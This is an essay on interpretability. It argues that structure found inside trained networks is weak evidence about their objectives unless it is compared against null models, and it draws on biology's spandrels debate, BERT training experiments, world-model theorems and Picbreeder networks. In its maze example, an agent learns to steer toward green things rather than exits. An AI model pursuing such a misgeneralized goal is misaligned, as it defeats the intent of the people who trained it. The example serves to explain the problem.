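# Why incidental internal structure weakens inferences from trained networks to their objectives

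## Inferring a network's objective from its internal structure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly its simple units affect one another. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that changes them little by little until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing programs are all made this way. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, often find structure they recognise, such as a unit that responds strongly to pictures of cats, or one that becomes active when a language model is about to produce French. Such structure can suggest what a network is for, much as a heart's valves suggest that it pumps blood. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the same structure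 was to appear under a different objective.

### From random weights to a trained network

The usual training procedure is gradient descent. Take a language model that learns to predict the next word. At each step it receives some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A formula converts the probability of the actual next word into a single number, the loss, which is high when the prediction was poor. Calculus then supplies, for every weight w, the derivative ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss L would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

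w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The process repeats with new text, and a language model goes through trillions of these small changes, according to Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

The update rule uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, with no information about better settings further away, so the random starting point and the order of the data can affect where the weights end up. If small changes to a weight don't affect the loss, its derivative is zero and the weight stays where it was. Both facts leave room for incidental structure, which is structure that exists for some reason other than being rewarded by the training objective. The reason might lie in the starting weights, the data, the architecture (the layout of units and connections) or the optimizer (the exact update rule).

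### Forward and backward inference

People reason about trained networks in two directions. The forward inference goes from what training rewards to what the network must contain. Predicting the next word well seems to require keeping track of grammar, so a model that predicts well should contain some representation of grammar. Selection theorems are attempts to make this reasoning rigorous by proving what must be true of any system that does well enough on a class of tasks. The backward inference goes from what the network contains to its objective. A researcher finds a part of the model that tracks grammar and concludes that training rewarded tracking it, or finds that a game-playing agent represents some outcome and concludes that this outcome is the agent's goal.

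An inference about a network's objective can concern either its training objective or a learned goal. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the network to improve, such as prediction loss or reward. Developers choose it, and anyone with the code can look it up. A learned goal is an outcome that the trained network steers towards, and it isn't written in the code. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is green in every training maze. An agent that steers towards exits and an agent that steers towards green things would earn the same reward in training, so knowing what training rewarded may not be enough to tell which goal an agent learned.

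The evidence needed also depends on the kind of claim a researcher makes about the structure. An encoding claim is that the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, carry certain information. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the activations. A use claim is that the information affects behaviour. Researchers usually test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations or weights and observe the output. An origin claim is that the structure exists because the objective rewarded it. Neither a probe nor an intervention on the trained network tests an origin claim directly.

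Researchers commonly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the field's failure modes reporting that a probe can read out a concept as evidence that the network computes it. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that work on the mechanisms inside networks has mostly described what they are, leaving open how and why they form.

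### The likelihood ratio

The backward inference is a case of weighing evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its form. Write S for the structure, "objective" for the hypothesis that training rewarded S, and "null" for the hypothesis that it did not:

odds after seeing S = odds before × P(S | objective) / P(S | null)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds on whether the objective rewarded S, and thinks S would appear with probability 0.9 if it did. If S would also appear with probability 0.6 without the reward, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the researcher should move from 50% to 60%. If S would appear with probability only 0.05 without the reward, the ratio is 18 and the researcher should move to about 95%, even though the probability of S with the reward is 0.9 in both cases.

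An argument of the form "this is what the objective would produce, and here it is" includes the probability of S under the objective, 0.9, but omits its probability under the alternative. A reader convinced by the argument has in effect assumed that the second probability is near zero. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, failing to find S has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, which lowers a 50% prior to 20%. So when a structure is common under both hypotheses, failing to find it can be stronger evidence than finding it.

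One way to estimate how often structure S appears without the supposed reward is to train a batch of networks without that reward and count how many develop S. If none of 20 such networks develops it, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 networks, which is feasible for small models but not for the largest. The result also depends on how S is described. Many networks would fit a loose description such as "some units respond to grammar", whether or not they were trained with the reward. A tighter description makes S rarer in networks trained without the reward, but usually also in networks trained with it, and the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

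### Two grades of null

A non-adaptive null is an explicit account of the structure we would expect in a network if its objective had not rewarded that structure. The term "non-adaptive" comes from biology, where it describes traits that natural selection did not favour.

The weakest comparison is with the untrained null: the same architecture with random weights, analysed by the same method. If the structure turns up there too, the architecture, the inputs and the method of analysis are enough to produce it, and the claim that it arose because training rewarded it loses most of its support. Several interpretability methods have failed tests against random networks. If the structure does not turn up, the comparison shows only that training contributed to it, not that training rewarded it. Training also exposes the network to the statistics of the data, favours whatever the optimizer finds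 easily, and rewards other structures that may bring this one along. So a structure can require training and still be incidental. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparison with randomised networks but calls it a low bar, and proposes further comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network at a time or using partly trained copies.

The matched-training null is stronger. The researcher trains a second network the same way but removes the supposed reward for the structure. For instance, to test whether a task rewards tracking verb tense, one could train the same architecture on a version of the task in which tense never affects the right answer, then probe for tense. If the probe still succeeds, its success on the original network was not evidence that the task needed tense. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties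 that their main task does not need.

A matched-training null is hard to build. Changing the data so that tense no longer matters will also change other statistics, and those changes might explain a difference between the two networks. The problem is worse for next-word prediction on general text, because almost any regularity in language helps a little with some prediction, so it is unclear what one would have to remove.

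### Spandrels and the adaptationist reply

Evolutionary biologists have argued for decades about a similar inference, most famously since *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) attacked what it called the adaptationist programme for breaking an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each one. Spandrels are the curved areas left between adjoining arches, and any dome set on arches has them. Under the dome of St Mark's in Venice, they hold mosaics of the four evangelists, which fit so well that a visitor might think the arches were built to create the spaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* quotes the accompanying warning to distinguish how a structure is used (a use claim) from the primary evolutionary reason it exists (an origin claim).

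In the best-known reply, *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, the biologist Ernst Mayr (1983) conceded that the attack on unsupported adaptive explanations was "fully justified" but defended the programme as a research method. He argued that almost any evolutionary change might have happened by chance but nobody can ever prove that one did, whereas a biologist can show that selection would have favoured a feature. Biologists should therefore try explanations by selection first, and tentatively attribute a feature to chance only when all of these have failed. Mayr also pointed to the approach's past successes. Asking why veins have valves was a major step in William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood, and physiologists would probably not know the functions of the thymus or the spleen if they had not habitually asked what organs are for.

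Queller (1995), in the parody *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, added the serious point that adaptive stories are hypotheses like any others. Biologists proposed them rapidly in the 1970s, sometimes well before they had the evidence, and by 1995 many had survived testing. Queller also observed that much of the literature citing Gould and Lewontin considers their non-adaptive alternatives, finds that they do not fit the case at hand, and settles on an adaptation.

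Mayr's argument carries over to networks reasonably well as advice about where to look, because asking what a component is for is a productive way to find out what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this methodological adaptationism and separates it from the empirical claim that selection is a sufficient explanation of most traits, which Mayr did not hold. The argument is weaker as a rule for reaching conclusions. Showing that selection would favour a feature supplies the numerator of the likelihood ratio, but not the denominator, which is the probability that the feature would appear without that selection. Mayr's excuse was that the denominator can't be measured, because nobody can run evolution again without the selection pressure. Researchers can train a neural network again without the corresponding pressure, if their budget allows.

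Biologists also disagree about whether constraints, such as the ways an embryo can develop, compete with adaptive explanations or are only background to them. Someone defending an objective-based account of a network can similarly argue that, given the architecture, the objective explains the structure. One proposal in biology is to compare lineages with and without the constraint. The equivalent for networks is to vary the architecture while holding the objective fixed, then vary the objective while holding the architecture fixed. If the structure changes with the architecture but stays the same across objectives, it is poor evidence about any of those objectives.

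### Interpretability creationism and the case of BERT

Naomi Saphra, a researcher who studies how language models change during training, brought the evolutionary argument to AI in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient. The title refers to methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it got there. Saphra argued that such methods invite just-so stories. A component may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, with a function early in training and none later, or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function. Saphra allowed that a finished model can support simple encoding claims, such as that certain neurons activate when a property is present. The essay proposed running the same analysis on several copies of the model saved earlier in training to see whether the story still makes sense.

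Saphra's main example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in words that its trainers have hidden from a sentence. It does this partly through components called attention heads. For each word, a head spreads a fixed amount of weight over the words of the text and draws information from those with the most weight. In trained BERT models, some heads specialise in grammar. For example, one puts most of its weight on a verb's subject, and another on its object. Researchers call this syntactic attention structure. By 2019, one team had shown that the specialised heads amount to a rough parse of the sentence, and another had shown that removing such heads hurts performance more than removing others.

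The removal result is not decisive, and Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* explains how it could mislead. The heads might form early, after which the model develops a better method that does not depend on them. By then the rest of the network would be entangled with their output, generating signals and cancelling them, so it would break when the heads were removed. Intervening on the finished model can also make a component look unimportant when the model needed it to reach its final solution. Another reason for doubt is that, across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the strength of the syntactic structure did not correlate significantly with prediction loss or grammatical ability.

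Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a team that included Saphra, therefore intervened on training itself. In ordinary runs they saw the syntactic structure appear abruptly about 20,000 steps in, together with a steep fall in the loss. Grammatical ability jumped immediately afterwards. They then added a term to the training loss,

L = L(masked words) + λ · (attention between syntactically connected words),

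with λ positive to suppress the structure and negative to promote it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. BLiMP consists of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, and blind guessing would score 0.50.

| Syntactic attention during training | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
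| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the heads throughout training removed the abrupt jump in grammatical ability and left the model worse on every measure. This is good evidence against the spandrel reading, in which the heads are a side effect with no bearing on performance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. "Necessary" seems a little strong for a fall from 0.74 to 0.67. They also note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the abilities.

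The remaining rows complicate the adaptive reading. Promoting the structure did not improve the grammar score at 100,000 steps and made the loss much worse. Suppressing it briefly at the start produced a slightly better model, although the advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. Chen and colleagues attribute these results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions first. At around 6,000 steps, the model with syntactic attention suppressed learned a competing strategy that ordinary training crowds out. When suppression continued well past that point, the model never recovered the syntactic structure. On this account, the objective does reward syntactic attention, and the optimizer's preference for simple solutions helps explain why it appears so early and so strongly.

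The suppressed BERT is almost a matched-training null, but the original objective still rewards the structure while the penalty directly discourages it. The experiment therefore mainly shows what the structure contributes to learning. It gives only indirect evidence about the structure's origin. Blocking the structure raises the loss, so gradient descent could lower the loss by developing it.

Many image classifiers develop neurons that respond almost exclusively to one class of image. In the Quanta interview, Saphra says that preventing these neurons from forming during training improves performance, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs.

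Biderman, Khan and colleagues, again including Saphra, make the current version of the argument in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). They point out that most studies of circuits, the small sub-networks that carry out particular computations, examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who find a circuit in one model typically do not know whether it would exist under another random seed.

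### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

The evolutionary comparison has limits. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, whereas gradient descent ordinarily updates a single network. Selection also acts on whole organisms. Mayr quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky as saying that it favours genotypes rather than separate traits. This is why a useless gene can spread by sitting next to a useful one. Gradient descent computes a separate derivative for each weight, so every weight that affects the loss gets its own correction.

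This difference favours the adaptationist when a by-product raises the loss, but counts against them when it leaves the loss unchanged. Gradient descent acts against a harmful by-product as soon as it raises the loss, without waiting for a lucky mutation, so the by-product should be less likely to persist than a mildly harmful trait in an animal. If a by-product doesn't change the loss, plain gradient descent will preserve it indefinitely. Many optimizers also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which erodes such leftovers but introduces a bias of its own. Incidental structure should therefore be most common where it doesn't affect the loss.

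Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent is a form of selection. Critics say that selection means variation followed by culling, and that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and nothing to accept or reject. Defenders reply that both processes search an enormous space of designs by small local steps without foresight. They can also cite a mathematical result: in a simple model where mutations are tiny and fitter variants are somewhat more likely to survive, the average evolutionary step points along the gradient of fitness. Critics answer that this holds only in the limit of vanishingly small steps. With mutations of realistic size, selection also depends on the curvature of the fitness landscape, while a gradient step depends only on the slope. And if pointing along the gradient on average is enough, nearly every optimizer that uses local information counts as selection,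 so the label distinguishes little. The critics seem to be right that the two are not strictly equivalent, but the case against unstated null hypotheses requires only that training can leave by-products.

Training might also select by amplifying useful patterns among the many that a large random network contains by accident. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) found something of this kind in two small language models from the Pythia family, whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. The team used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to follow individual features across seven points in training. About 50 features in each model, which the team calls a scaffold, persisted through most of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73% of the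 scaffold was present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger, although the smaller model still predicted text poorly. About a third of the features were weakly active at step 0, before any training.

These features appear early partly because of how they were defined. To count, a feature had to be stable in at least four of the six snapshots after step 0, which excludes anything that appeared after step 40,000. In addition, the set of inputs that activate each feature settles early, but the feature's effect on the output takes shape much later. When the team replaced the output directions in the finished smaller model with those from step 1,000, it did about as much damage as deleting the features. A feature that forms early is also not necessarily incidental, because gradient descent is already optimizing the objective in the first thousand steps. The features already active at step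 0 are better candidates for incidental structure, because they originated in the random initial weights.

Yet the scaffold still affects the finished models' performance. Deleting it from the smaller model raised the prediction loss by 0.90 nats (the unit of loss), from a final value of about 2.9. Deleting a similar number of broad but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57 nats, and deleting narrow ones had no measurable effect. The ranking is uncertain, because the margins of error on the first two figures overlap, and in the larger model deleting the narrow features raised the loss more than deleting the less persistent ones did. Almost all of the damage in the smaller model came from deleting features that respond to inputs such as encoding errors and fragments of characters. Deleting the features with readable meanings had no detectable effect.

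A network can rely heavily on incidental structure. Random weights may supply a pattern that later training builds on, much as the mosaicists of St Mark's designed their mosaics around the spandrels. Incidental structure can also do harm. If the agent in the maze learns to steer towards green things because the exits in training were green, that goal is a by-product of the colouring, and it will take the agent to the wrong place in a maze where the exit is red.

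## A theorem that capable agents must contain world models

The forward inference, from training objective to internal structure, usually rests on plausibility. In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a research programme to replace such guesses with selection theorems. These would apply to agents shaped by evolution or market competition as well as by machine-learning training. Most results so far cover a single feature, such as the form of an agent's goals, and few mention a selection process. They typically show that any agent lacking the feature does worse than some agent that has it, but not that training would produce the better agent.

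In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. "World model" here means a set of estimates of how the environment changes when the agent acts. A representation of the environment's current state would not count.

### States, goals and failure rates

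The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state s exactly and chooses an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can reach every state from every other state. A world model is a table with an estimate of P for every combination of s, a and s′.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Larger goals combine these in a fixed order or join them with "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

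An agent is a policy, meaning a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works or how it learned.

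### How choices reveal probabilities

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on the same transition. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and the agent's goal is to push it ten times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options. For r = 2, the first option succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62, so the best agent picks the second. For r = 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so the best agent picks the first. An experimenter who raises r from 0 to 10 and notes where the choice changes can conclude that the door opens on between about 26% and 36% of pushes, without observing any pushes. Using more pushes narrows the range but makes the goal deeper.

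Imperfect agents blur the flip. With δ = 0.1 the agent must still flip in the same place, because picking the worse option at r = 2 would give it only 62% of the best achievable success. With δ = 0.4 it could get away with that choice, and the estimate would be less precise. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

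If n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45, and the error for a transition with P = 0.5 is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. The same limit applies to an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, if its goals go as deep as 451. Even an agent that often fails must therefore be accurate if it is competent over long sequences.

The limit is much weaker for rare events. For P = 0.01, the error is at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. So the theorem would allow an agent to do well on every goal up to depth 51 while its choices implied that a one-in-a-hundred accident never happens. The limit falls to half of P at a depth of about 880. Richens and colleagues write that agents that are suboptimal or have limited horizons need only learn sparse models covering the more common transitions.

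Myopic agents, which optimize only for the next step, need no world model in this sense. An agent trying to open the door in one step must pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to represent how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can derive non-trivial bounds on the transition probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's policy.

They also tried the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Longer records produced more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall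 stayed within 4%. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the method to work in simple environments, though one small random environment is weak evidence about others.

### What the theorem leaves open

The extraction procedure uses only the agent's policy, so it works even when the weights are secret. This helps anyone auditing a closed system, but it limits what the theorem can show about internal structure. Richens and colleagues point out that the policy is a function of the network's activations, and conclude that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model. This is true only in a loose sense, because the experimenter estimates each transition probability by comparing the agent's choices across a whole series of goals, each presented separately. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy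 the theorem. Anyone could work out from it how often the door opens, even though no entry contains that probability and nothing in the table computes it.

Real networks are too small to hold such a table, which is a good reason to expect something more compact. But the reason comes from the size of the network and not from the theorem. To predict what a researcher will find inside a trained network, one needs several further premises:

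- Training really does produce an agent with a low failure rate on deep goals, including the odd either-or goals in the proof.
- The network has too little room to memorise its choices, or training favours compact solutions, so the network stores something equivalent to the transition probabilities once and draws on it for many goals.
- A probe can read that information from the activations during a single run.
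- The network consults the information when it chooses actions.

The last premise is a use claim, and Richens and colleagues say their proof does not establish it. An agent might have a world model in their sense and never plan with it. They are also wary of testing use by intervention, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edited representation, they argue, assumes that it already has a causal world model. This worry seems overstated, because researchers can make the edit and see whether the agent adapts.

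Even if all four premises hold, the theorem does not show where an agent's world model came from. Suppose that one agent learned from rewards for reaching goals, another learned by imitating an expert, and engineers built a simulator into a third. If all three have the same low failure rate on deep goals, the theorem guarantees a world model in each. Finding one then has probability 1 under every hypothesis about its origin, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The theorem holds however an agent was produced, so the fact that success requires a world model does not imply that a particular objective put it there by rewarding it. The absence of a world model would be more informative, because an agent whose choices imply badly wrong probabilities for common transitions cannot be reliably competent at deep goals.

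The theorem sets only a minimum for what the network contains. An agent that meets it may also carry extra copies of the required information, remnants of early training, or facts on which no goal depends. The minimum can leave out causal information. If two features of the environment change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually fit either direction of cause and effect, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without any information about which feature affects the other.

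### The good regulator theorem and the 2026 extensions

An older result, the good regulator theorem, shows how much can depend on what counts as a model. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970, and it is usually summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. They then interpreted this mapping from states to responses as the model. But the mapping can be constant, so a wedge that holds a door shut would count as a model of the wind because it responds identically to every gust. The newer theorem avoids this problem because no constant response succeeds across the whole range of either-or goals.

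Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the assumptions further. In this version the agent may choose at random, needs to do well only on average, and may see only part of its environment. Each test is a bet on whether a certain outcome will follow a certain sequence of actions. If the outcome has probability p, write m = |p − ½| for its distance from an even chance. An agent that backs the less likely side with probability w falls short of the best agent by

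δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent with a shortfall of 0.03 can make the wrong bet only 4% of the time when an outcome has p = 0.8, but about three-quarters of the time when p = 0.51. Good performance therefore constrains an agent only on questions with a fairly clear answer. Even a perfect record of such bets shows only whether each probability is above or below one half. Nayebi had to vary the odds to recover the probability itself.

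The main new result shows when an agent's memory must distinguish situations that look the same. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the routes that led to each corridor must bet badly in at least one. So if an agent does well on average across such cases, its memory must preserve the distinction. This answers a question that Richens and colleagues left open, since their proof covered only agents that see the full state of their environment.

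Nayebi derives more striking conclusions from the same argument, but they are weaker than their names suggest. If the tests fall into separate groups, the agent must have "informational modularity", which means that its memory preserves the distinctions needed for every group. The network need not store these distinctions in separate parts, as long as it loses none of them. If the right answer to the same question changes between regimes, such as when a predator is near and when none is, the memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions because they could influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes clear that this is not a claim about feelings. The proof would apply equally to regimes unrelated to emotion, such as whether a shop is open.

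Nayebi also stresses that what an agent must contain depends on the tests, and that no theorem of this type can show that it must draw distinctions the tests don't cover. One corollary makes the stronger claim that any two capable agents share the same internal distinctions, up to relabelling, but to prove it Nayebi has to assume that each agent's memory contains no distinctions beyond those the tests require.

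*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows most clearly how little an agent may do with its world model. It extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below ½, and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, an optimal agent makes one considered choice between the two options and moves at random afterward. The goals have no deadline, so random moves eventually bring it back to the door as often as necessary, and the door's probability matters only for the first move. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that it does fail if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the hidden states. Cifuentes also proves that the agent only has to master goals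 with two alternative sequences, and that for deterministic agents the error then shrinks as log n / n.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubted that any realistic agent meets the original premise. They considered agents that are less than optimal and choose by the current state alone, and proved that for any δ below 1, some sufficiently deep goal will push such an agent's failure rate above δ. The intuition is that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible at each of 300 steps does only about 5% as well overall. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals for which the best achievable success depends only on that transition. For a certified transition,

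|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

At n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this limit is considerably tighter than the original, but the error it permits for a rare transition is still larger than the transition's probability.

| True probability P | Largest error, Richens and colleagues | Largest error, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.013 |

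The tighter limit requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator, as a reference for certification. Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, because poor performance there could come from bad planning as easily as from a wrong model. In a maze with 625 states, their agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when both lay at certified transitions. When the task depended on uncertified ones, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Because the team had given this agent an explicit table of estimated probabilities to plan with, the experiment tests the certificates, but not whether training would produce a world model in an agent without one.

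### The same picture from two different networks

These theorems concern behaviour, so if two networks behave identically, either both meet the theorems' conditions or neither does, however much they differ inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) built such pairs of networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*.

Each of their networks produces one image. The network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the full image, which therefore shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can view any internal unit the same way, by plotting its activation at every pixel.

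The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced offspring by altering the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding units or connections. Nobody set an overall target, and visitors followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull's colour at every pixel, which produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

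The evolved network and its trained copy have different internal patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network uses only 24 distinct patterns in total. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the output, not in any of the 12 internal layers, and the units show a patchwork of fine, irregular detail that bears little resemblance to a skull. The team also varied single weights. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another produces something like a wink, while in the copy every weight distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they display to show both networks at their best, and published all the others. They call the evolved network's structure a unified factored representation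 and the copy's a fractured entangled representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a Picbreeder butterfly, whose trained copy has asymmetric activation patterns.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the copy might be just as orderly, with its order spread across combinations of units, where examining one unit at a time would miss it. They looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, and the evolved network still varied in meaningful ways. The disorder also persisted after a switch to a more standard type of unit.

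Both networks draw a symmetric skull, so anyone working from behaviour alone would find the symmetry in both. But only the evolved network builds the two halves largely from the same parts. A researcher who knew the exact target, and knew that a network had matched it, could not have predicted which arrangement it used.

The tidy structure is no better as evidence about the objective. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and the skull inherited it. The symmetry is incidental structure that happens to be useful for drawing a skull. So a researcher who found it would be wrong to conclude that training had rewarded symmetry as a means of drawing the skull.

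### Why one network is tidy and the other is not

The two procedures differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that gradient descent is to blame. Picbreeder also used human selectors, started with small networks that grew, and had no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets. The resulting networks had far more units and connections than the originals, which hints that open-ended search matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human visitors. Its skull network fell between the original Picbreeder network and the one trained by gradient descent. Changing its weights usually left something that still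 looked like a skull, but no weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye.

The architecture also matters. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised most of the weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the order returned, including a strong tendency towards left-right symmetry. They also took a dense, disorderly network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights produced nothing comparable, so sparseness alone does not explain the result.

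The same team varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction. For each picture, order peaked at a particular depth and, in their words, "drops rapidly when the network is made either shallower or deeper". That depth differed from picture to picture. The objective was the same at every depth, so this is the kind of comparison biologists propose for separating constraint from adaptation. A small change in architecture greatly altered the structure.

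The measurement is rough, however. Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Their score is the proportion of weights for which the answer was yes. A weight with almost no effect on the picture would also pass this test, so a high score can reflect robustness as well as good organisation. Their theoretical explanation is also shaky. They predict in the text that the share of all successful weight settings that are orderly approaches 1 at the ideal size, but the accompanying table lists 0.0026 for a target made of three parts.

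A larger limitation is that each network learns only one picture. Training covers every pixel, so the network never receives a new input and gains nothing from finding a general rule. For a network that had to draw thousands of skulls, representing symmetry once might be more efficient. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for future work. The little evidence so far suggests otherwise. When Do and colleagues trained one network on three pictures with the same pruning, the orderly features disappeared, though three unrelated pictures may have too little in common for shared features to help. The range of orderly examples is also narrow. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) again takes its orderly networks from Picbreeder, where people had already picked out the interesting results from a vast number of shapeless blobs.

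Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large language models is indirect. When they asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it answered correctly in all three trials, but with three chickens, two ducks and four geese it was wrong in all three. They take this as a sign that the model had separate mechanisms for counting in different contexts. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but we can't tell from correct answers alone whether it has a single way of counting or several that now cover more cases.

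## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Researchers can test the forward inference directly in navigation by training thousands of small networks on one task and counting how many develop the predicted structure. A selection theorem might show that a good navigator must encode its position, but it would not specify the format of the code. Several prominent studies concluded that the task also leads to a particular format, the hexagonal firing pattern of grid cells in the mammalian brain.

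### Grid cells and path integration

Even without outside cues, a foraging rodent can estimate its position and return home in a roughly straight line (Burak and Fiete, 2008, *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*). It does this by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration.

In 2005 neuroscientists reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies input to the hippocampus. As an animal moves, each grid cell fires at regularly spaced spots that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. The lattice is called hexagonal because every spot has six nearest neighbours. A rodent has a handful of groups of these cells, called modules. Cells in one module share a spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire at one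 or several seemingly random locations.

In their review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain why this code suits path integration. If each place cell fires at one location, the active cell and a step north determine the next active cell, but the brain needs a separate cell for every location. Cells that fire at several irregular locations can cover more ground in combination, but the brain has to learn how each combination changes with each step. Within a grid module, a step north from any location where one cell fires leads to a location where the same second cell fires. Several modules together can distinguish many locations.

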